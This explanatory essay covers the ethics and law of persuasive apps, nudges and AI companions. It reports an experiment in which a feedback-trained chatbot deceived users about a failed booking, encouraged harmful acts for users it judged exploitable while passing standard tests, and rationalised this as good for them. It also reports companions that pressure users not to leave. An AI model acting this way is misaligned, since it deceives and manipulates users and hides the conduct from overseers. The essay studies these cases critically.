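A streak counter in a language app is in plain view, and most users probably know it is meant to make them afraid of breaking the streak. The influence becomes partly hidden if the app has tested warnings on each user and sends them when that person is most likely to panic. A warning at 11:50 p.m. also leaves little time to consider whether practising is worth staying up for. Someone who breaks a 200-day streak keeps the Spanish they have learned, so an app that implied otherwise would be encouraging a false belief. But a user who enjoys the streak for its own sake isn't mistaken to be sorry about losing it.

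Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who wrote an early philosophical account of manipulation, describe a patient who takes a medicine only to avoid upsetting the doctor. A software coach that is affectionate after a workout and curt after a missed one applies the same kind of pressure. Even a user who sees what is happening may dislike the cold reply, which gives them no information about whether to exercise. If the software has no feelings, guilt about letting it down is also misplaced. Praise for a hard run is different because it is about the run. Some people might still choose a strict coach, and a few users of the exercise chatbot Beebo asked for more pressure.

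An AI companion that says "You said Maya's father died in March. Do you want to call her?" gives the user a good reason to call and leaves the decision to them. The companion would be manipulating the user if it claimed, without evidence, that Maya felt abandoned, or if it refused to chat until the user had called her. Some apps apply the same pressure when users say goodbye, though for a worse purpose.

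People need facts about what a donation achieves in order to think about giving, so the AI fundraiser that outdid professional canvassers seems to pass Sunstein's test. But a chatbot can choose true facts that draw attention away from other relevant ones, and the way it presents them also matters. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports that stating a true fact about a product's sustainability did not raise sustainable choices above chance. Presenting the same fact through established behavioural techniques roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice, bringing the share of such choices to between 62% and 71%. Those shoppers had little to lose, because all the options matched their preferences and they remained satisfied. A donor gives up money, so there is more reason to ask how much of the fundraiser's effect comes from the facts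 rather than how they are presented.

### Is shaping rewards always manipulative?

Critics can argue that a tool wrongs its users whenever it makes good behaviour more rewarding, however good the results:

1. Shaping rewards changes what people do by changing how actions feel, without giving them a better reason to act.
2. Influence of this kind gets round people's judgement.
3. Getting round someone's judgement is manipulative, and wrong to some degree even if it does them good.

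The claim about reasons is too broad, since two dollars for a successful day is an open offer that people can weigh up, and a friend to run with makes the run better. The claim does fit the late-night streak warning and the curt coach, which make missing a day unpleasant without making the activity more worthwhile.

Feelings can also help people judge well. Graphic films about texting while driving may contain nothing new to viewers, but they make a real danger vivid, and many people would not call them manipulative. A graph that makes a distant health benefit feel closer could do something similar, as long as it does not exaggerate the benefit.

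The moral claim is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. He seems justified, but it would have been better to find another way, which suggests that manipulation is at least somewhat bad even when it helps. Sunstein offers two explanations. Manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator instead of what is good for them. In an interview, he gave the example of manipulating people into spending hours on social media (American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026)).

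The philosopher Shlomo Cohen disputes that manipulation is usually bad. He counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes well, and thinks most of it is harmless. But an app can repeat a successful technique on millions of people every day, unlike a friend who is occasionally tactful.

### Three replies

Defenders of nudges often reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door and make the rival late for his interview. The defenders' argument also covers only part of what apps do, because an app has to put its menus in some order but can work without streaks.

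Another reply is that the user chose the goal. This partly answers the charge that a tool overrides people's judgement. A runner who set an alarm on Sunday but stays in bed on Monday may already be acting against their better judgement, so pressure to get up does not cause the mistake that Noggle's later theory describes. The philosopher Massimo Renzo objects that someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal still does not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

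Renzo's objection is weaker if the user has also agreed to the method. A user who asks for a strict coach, knows how it will behave and can switch it off has given much better consent than one who ticks "help me walk more" and then gets guilt-inducing messages they never asked for. Little research has looked at what health apps need to ask. Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues reviewed 92 studies of persuasive health software in *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications* (2025) and found that researchers had paid too little attention to consent and manipulation. None of the studies focused on long-term effects.

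The remaining reply is that an influence is acceptable if the designer discloses it. Disclosure would be of little use if nudges stopped working once people knew about them, as the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009, writing that they "work best in the dark".

### Does disclosure weaken nudges?

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications that compared a nudge with the same nudge plus an explanation. Adding an explanation, if anything, made people more likely to do what the designers wanted, and this effect was of medium size. The explanation had no clear effect on people's attitudes, such as whether they felt the nudge threatened their freedom.

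About 88% of these results concerned defaults, or preselected options, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or online setting. Few studies included a group with no nudge, and when Bruns's team looked only at those, the apparent benefit of disclosure was no longer statistically significant. The results are decent evidence that designers can disclose a default without weakening its effect much, but they are of little use for judging streaks, guilt or a coach's tone.

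Defaults may still work when disclosed because people treat them as advice. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which preselected courses were more popular when students learned that the university administration had chosen them. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) report in *Transparent by choice* that proactively disclosing online defaults increased compliance with them. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* reports that shoppers found a prefilled grocery cart much more acceptable when they knew about it.

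Disclosure made much more difference with a persuasive chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. Before the conversation, some people saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. Others also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

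| Information people received | Shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

At least 98% of people in every group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, which may be why the label made no difference. Learning the chatbot's purpose halved the shift in opinion, so about half of its influence seems to have depended on people not knowing that purpose. On the hidden-influence definition, this counts against a chatbot that conceals its purpose, even if everything it says is true.

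The drop may exaggerate how much honest persuasion relies on concealment. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal is a good reason to distrust it, so some people may have discounted good arguments because they disliked the source. A chatbot that said at the start that it was raising money might lose less of its effect. The experiment also measured opinions on 60 policies that the researchers chose because earlier participants were easy to persuade about them, so donations could respond differently.

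The contrast with defaults makes sense because a default still saves effort once people know about it, whereas someone who took a chatbot for a neutral adviser has reason to reconsider its advice on learning that it works for a campaign. A designer could therefore test a feature by explaining it to some users and measuring how much of its effect remains. This test would not catch everything, because the curt coach might work just as well after its makers had explained it.

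### Who decides what is healthy or prosocial?

Thaler and Sunstein call their approach libertarian paternalism. The Philosophers' Magazine explains that it is paternalistic because it tries to influence people's choices for their own good, and libertarian because people can easily avoid the influence, for example by ticking a box to leave a default savings plan. Critics object that somebody has to decide what is good for people, and that person may be wrong or have interests of their own. For example, an insurer might promote whatever reduces next year's claims.

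Health apps should let users choose their own goals, within limits. An app should not help someone with anorexia lose weight, even if they ask. But most cases are less extreme, and users often know things the designer does not. For example, a user may be caring for a sick parent and need sleep more than exercise.

Prosocial goals are harder because they also affect other people. An app that always encouraged apologies would sometimes press the injured party to say sorry, or send someone back to an abusive partner. People also disagree about which causes deserve money. Even the AI facilitators described earlier shifted some charities' shares of the budget, although they were only meant to help the discussion.

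Designers cannot entirely avoid judgements about what matters, since even a coach that never mentions other people reflects one. But they can impose less on users by asking what they want first. A donation tool can ask people which causes they care about before it makes suggestions, and a companion can ask whether the user wants to repair a friendship before it drafts an apology. This restraint matters more for AI than for human advisers, because a popular chatbot could press the same view on millions of people. A doctor with an odd idea of the good life reaches a few thousand patients, and other doctors will disagree.

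### When the tool changes the preferences that judge it

Letting users decide assumes that the tool does not change their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

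Suppose, for example, that Alice values each week of healthy encouragement at +2 and would initially rate a week of being soothed into eating fast food at −10. After one week of soothing, she stops worrying and rates each later week of it at +6.

| What the assistant does for ten weeks | Total of Alice's ratings at the time | Total by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages healthy eating | 10 × 2 = 20 | 20 |
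| Soothes her worries | −10 + 9 × 6 = 44 | 10 × −10 = −100 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings she gives at the time will soothe her. Carroll's team represents this by giving a person different reward functions in different states of mind. A reward function is a rule that assigns a value to each thing the AI might do. When these functions disagree about what the AI should do, there is no mathematical way to decide which should count.

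Making the assistant more short-sighted would help in this example, since soothing has no advantage when it plans four weeks ahead or less. But short-sightedness encourages other kinds of harmful influence, such as clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later. If the assistant instead judged everything by Alice's original preferences, it would still refuse if she recovered her health and wanted a burger on her birthday. It might even discourage her from changing her mind.

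Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows an AI to influence someone only if that person, in every state of mind they might come to have, would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This rules out what happened to Alice, but in some cases it leaves the AI no option except to do nothing. Carroll's team is still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

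User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool that shapes rewards has done any good. In the trial by Ibrahim's team, an agreeable chatbot seems to have changed the standard by which people judged their friends. A developer could ask people beforehand which changes they would welcome, ask again months after they stop using the tool, and measure results that do not depend on opinion, such as blood sugar. Someone who wanted to like running and now does would pass this test easily, since they approved of the change both before and after it happened.

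### Training on users' approval

Alice's case is hypothetical, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced something similar in an experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small open language model that its developers had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model to produce more of the kind of reply that got a thumbs-up.

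In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another setting, the ticket-booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed this behaviour.

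Attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. When the therapy model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. An AI coach's claim to act in its user's interests is therefore poor evidence that it does.

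The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward bad behaviour. It shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often commercial chatbots behave this way. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, which suggests that the concern is not just theoretical.

Training a model on its users' approval may be riskier than training it on the fixed sets of comparisons that did little to increase flattery in the study by Yang's team. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers, but may have a lot about its users. The training can therefore reward whatever wins approval from a particular kind of user.

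Nobody in the experiment told the model to exploit gullible people, and philosophers disagree about whether influence has to be intentional to count as manipulation. Michael Klenk argues that manipulating people means influencing them without caring whether the influence gives them good reasons for what they do. This definition seems the most useful here because it puts the responsibility on developers. A company that trains an AI coach on thumbs-up ratings and never checks how the coach earns them has been careless, whether or not the coach's behaviour counts as manipulation.

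### Commitment devices

The alternatives to steering people leave more of the work to them. One is a commitment device, which lets people restrict their own later choices, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse fast food. The phone limits in the digital addiction experiment and the gym-only audiobooks are other examples. The user chooses both the goal and the method, and nothing is hidden.

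In a 2010 paper, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a strict commitment device with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could pay into a savings account for six months and lost all the money if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, but it seems to have helped many of them. The share who passed the test was about three percentage points higher among everyone offered the account than in the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months.

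Commitment devices also raise the question of whether to follow the rule Alice set earlier or what she wants now. If she is ill or her plans have changed, she may have a good reason to break her own rule. One compromise is to let people cancel at any time but make the cancellation take effect the next day. The delay is usually long enough for a passing craving to fade, and it still lets people drop a rule they no longer want.

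### Boosts

In 2017 Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with what they call boosts, which build people's ability to make their own choices. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, while teaching customers to rearrange their own kitchens is a boost. Boosts are hard to deliver covertly because people have to take part. People can also keep using a skill after they stop using the app that taught it.

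Nudges can also have a lasting effect, but it may only be a reflex. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), familiar designs that push people to accept tracking had no clear effect on their choices, but two of three designs that pushed them towards privacy did. One possible explanation is that years of pressure had already taught people to click "accept" whatever the design.

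One of the best-studied skills is making if–then plans, such as "if it is 12:30 on Tuesday, I will walk to the river". In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people reached their goals. Publication bias may have inflated this, as it did for nudges. Boosts also take effort to learn, so the people who most need help may be the least likely to learn them, and people who already know how to plan may still not follow through.

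### Questions and reflection

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI should ask people questions that help them think instead of nudging them towards a chosen result. This respects users more than a guilt trip does, but questions can steer too. A coach that used motivational interviewing but never asked about people's reasons for staying the same would be pushing them in one direction. Even so, people can hear the question and answer that they are happy as they are.

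Reflection can also make people feel worse. Niess, Knaving and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fitness Tracker Visualisations to Avoid Rumination*, showed 165 people different displays of unmet fitness goals. Bar graphs supported useful reflection better, while multicoloured charts caused more rumination, which means dwelling on a failure without solving it. *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026) argues that people may ruminate if a tool helps them understand a problem but not act on it, and proposes following reflection with a plan. After a bad week, a coach might ask what got in the way and then what the user wants to try next.

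A smartwatch app called Mikro lets people set very small goals during the day. Gouveia, Karapanos and Themistocleous (2026), in *Breaking it Down*, gave it to 16 people for 27 days and found that they often adjusted their goals and used short gaps in the day to move. The study is too small to show whether this works better than a timed prompt. But the person wearing the watch knows whether they have ten free minutes, which an algorithm such as PEARL's has to guess.

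## What does the law require of persuasive apps and AI companions?

Regulators usually have to prove that a product caused harm or is likely to, whereas an ethical objection to a guilt-inducing coach doesn't require such proof. As of early December 2026, few laws in force deal directly with addictive design or emotional dependence, and the American state laws that do so impose only modest requirements. The European Union has proposed much stricter rules, but its Parliament and member states have not yet approved them.

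### Manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same threshold of harm.

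That threshold is hard to meet in a case against a companion app that begs users not to leave. In De Freitas's experiment, begging kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than a neutral reply did. A regulator could probably show that the plea was manipulative and that people stayed because of it, but 26 seconds is not significant harm. The regulator would need evidence of what happens to someone who gets such pleas every night for a year. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time and the company need not have intended it, but there must still be evidence that the harm is likely.

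Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service in May that the EU had no law specific to AI companions, although the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law might each apply to them. BEUC, a European consumer group, calls the AI Act's safeguards "feeble" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

### Addictive design

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which is already in force, requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to users' wellbeing. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this rule through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation algorithm. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. A company can reply to a preliminary finding before the Commission makes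 its decision. The finding was still preliminary in late September, when *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) reviewed the DSA cases.

On 11 November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover any business that sells to EU consumers. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), services would have to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to encourage it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds that the proposal would ban interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", allow fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and apply 12 months after it becomes law.

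The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, 2026). This matters because consumer law mainly protects decisions about buying things, and someone who keeps watching free videos isn't buying anything.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. The Netflix trial supports her point, since many participants had left autoplay on even though they didn't like it. A default of "off" would help many more people than a switch they have to find. The Commission estimates that the whole proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but this figure includes lost time and so depends on the value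 assigned to an hour of scrolling.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, would go further for children. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms to operate in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly, which seems to cover streaks. Children under 13 generally could not have their own accounts, and those aged 13 or 14 could have only limited accounts supervised by a parent. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

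California and New York have passed laws against "addictive feeds" for minors, which they define by how the feed works rather than how it affects people. Under California's SB 976, signed in 2024, a feed is addictive if it selects posts using information about the user or their device, with some exceptions. Platforms need a parent's consent to show one to a child. This definition is easy to check, but it would exclude an endless feed of the newest posts and probably include a feed that used a teenager's survey answers to learn which posts were worth seeing. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. New York's law, also from 2024, takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she published in draft in September 2025.

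### Emotional dependence

Rules on AI companions range from brief reminders to limits on how a chatbot may behave.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 of the General Business Law | All users | A procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm; a notice that the user is not talking to a human, repeated at least every three hours | In force since 5 November 2025 |
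| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | A suicide-prevention procedure; a notice wherever users might think the chatbot is human; a reminder for minors to take a break every three hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Minors | No simulated relationships likely to create emotional dependence; by default, no use of past conversations except for safety | Proposed 17 September 2026 |
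| China, draft measures on human-like AI | All users, with extra duties towards minors and older people | No designing for dependence or to replace social contact; a reminder to pause after two hours; no obstructing users who want to leave | Published for comment in December 2025 |

Neither American law forbids a company to make its chatbot as hard to leave as possible. An early version of California's bill would have stopped companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The three-hour reminders will also reach few people. Participants in the trial by Fang's team spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, so almost none would have seen one. The heaviest users, whom people worry about most, might see the reminders, but they are easy to dismiss. People injured by a violation of California's law can sue for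 at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can enforce New York's law.

Legislators also have to decide what counts as a companion. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares the two states' definitions. California's covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. New York's applies only if the system remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asked how its user felt could therefore fall outside New York's law, however attached the user became. In the survey by Kirk's team, most of the British adults who turned to AI for company used general-purpose chatbots. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, on the website of Virginia's legislative services agency, concludes that policy cannot meaningfully separate companions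 from chatbots that people use for companionship. The KIDS Act has two categories but puts the same duties on both.

The text of the EU's KIDS Act targets chatbot designs that are likely to turn companionship into dependence, but it does not ban emotional engagement (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, described it more broadly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

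Roeingh worries that Article 14 does not mention model training, even though training can make a chatbot warm and agreeable without anyone choosing those traits. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the article covers "system behaviours" as well as design features. A provider would therefore be responsible for how its chatbot acts, whatever the cause.

The limit on memory is harder to defend. It would stop a companion from opening a conversation with something a child confided the day before, but in Kirk's trial of adults, memory did little to make a chatbot more appealing. Memory can also protect children. If a child mentioned suicide last night, the chatbot needs access to that conversation today, which is why the proposal makes an exception for safety.

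China's draft came closest to banning a specific tactic that researchers have measured, because its rule on leaving would probably have barred companions from pleading with departing users. The draft also told providers to watch for signs of dependence and step in, which would have required them to monitor users' emotions closely. China has since introduced measures, which China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) presents as a balance between social benefits and the risk of overreliance.

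### What juries have found and what states allege

American courts have moved faster than legislators. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube and failed to warn users of the dangers. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to both platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. Both companies said they would appeal.

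American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers had to blame the apps' design rather than their content. Researchers have seldom managed to separate the effects of the two, even with thousands of participants, but the jurors had to do so for one person, whose difficulties Meta blamed on her home life. Their verdict that the design was a substantial cause of her suffering is a legal finding about her case and only weak evidence of what infinite scroll does to teenagers in general. Companies still have a strong financial reason to take the verdict seriously, because they face thousands of similar claims.

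A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about child sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety, so it is less relevant to addictive design.

The claims against OpenAI are still allegations. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policy. It also faces more than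 a dozen private suits. A claim that a company misled its customers can be easier to prove than a claim that its chatbot caused a particular death, since the state can compare what the company said with what it knew.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, including that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot. Because of the settlement, the court will not rule on whether the chatbot caused his death.

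### Testing for dependence that takes months

The KIDS Act covers features "likely" to create dependence, so a regulator would not have to show that a child had become dependent, but it would need some basis for predicting it. Roeingh describes an AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message would pass a check for harmful content, and any harm would come from months of such messages.

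The cheapest way to test an AI companion is with simulated users. A language model can play a lonely 13-year-old through six months of daily chats in an afternoon, while testers count how often the companion claims to be hurt or discourages the child from seeing friends. De Freitas's team used a similar method, with much shorter conversations, to find the pressure companions put on users who say goodbye. Such tests are good evidence of how a chatbot behaves, but not of how a real child would respond.

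To measure the effect on people, a provider could randomly give some new users a version without the suspect feature and compare the groups months later. Suppose 4% of users become dependent within six months on a plain version and 5% on an affectionate one. The trial would need about 6,700 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is a huge study for a university but a routine experiment for a company with 20 million users. If the company already gives everyone the affectionate version, the trial would expose nobody to extra risk. Testing only new users also avoids taking a companion away from people already attached to it.

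The trial would have to measure dependence as well as minutes of use. Researchers could ask whether users felt distressed when they could not reach the chatbot, whether they had tried to cut down and failed, and how often they saw friends. Children's answers may be unreliable, so parents' reports would help, although a child may hide the relationship from their parents.

After release, a provider can watch for warning signs such as long sessions at night. These signs are worth investigating, but they are weak evidence that the app is harming users, because loneliness can cause heavy use as well as result from it.

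Companies hold most of the data and have little incentive to find a problem. In Europe, the DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest services, and the EU recently added ChatGPT to that group (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)). Small companion apps are harder to reach. The KIDS Act would exempt micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release, so some of the least careful products may face the fewest legal requirements. Many companion apps come from businesses of this size. Rijo cites a count of 337 apps earning money in mid-2025, with the top tenth taking 89% of the revenue. The other 300 or so would have averaged about $30,000 each in the first half of that year.

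### The case against broad rules

Writing for ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, Ambrose (2026) argues for narrower rules in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. She argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies, such as age checks for everyone and bans for minors, which cut children off from useful tools and make adults hand over more personal data. With nearly 100 state bills on chatbots, companies could also face rules that conflict from state to state. She would instead have parents mark a child's device once, which would signal to apps that the user is a minor. She also calls for better parental controls, standards for conversations about suicide, and more research.

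Her scepticism about time limits and vague talk of "addiction" fits the evidence fairly well, since time spent is a poor measure of harm. Her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" fits it less well, because flattery affected apologies in Cheng's experiments, although those participants were adults. Parental controls also depend on attentive parents, and a child may confide in a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents.

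California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar worry in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right about the effect, because no developer can promise that a chatbot will never say something harmful.

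Bans can also take away support that people value. Replika's users grieved when the company removed a feature in 2023, and some lonely teenagers may have nobody else to talk to late at night. There is little evidence that companions relieve loneliness for more than a few minutes, and almost none of it comes from children, so it is hard to say how much children would lose under a ban. Prohibiting guilt-inducing goodbyes would take very little away from a lonely teenager. Legislators have less evidence to justify banning companions altogether, which might deprive that teenager of more.

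### Does the law treat beneficial persuasion differently?

The preamble to the EU AI Act says that the ban on manipulation should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, that meets medical standards and has the patient's consent. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. It concluded that the ban would not apply, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. This reasoning permits hidden influence on the ground that the result is good for the person, which is further than many philosophers would go.

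The newer proposals mostly regulate features, whatever their purpose. The KIDS Act's rule on streaks covers social media and video platforms, so it would not reach a language or exercise app. The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act might apply to such an app if its maker could foresee compulsive use. An off switch would do little harm to a good app, because people who like their streaks could keep them.

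Rules on companions could hinder prosocial design more. Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a draft that the American campaign group offers to legislators, would restrict "companionship nudging" of minors, which includes prompting a user to return for emotional support. A message asking a shy 14-year-old how lunch with a classmate went might count. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would also make that message harder to send, because by default the chatbot could not use the conversation in which the child planned the lunch.
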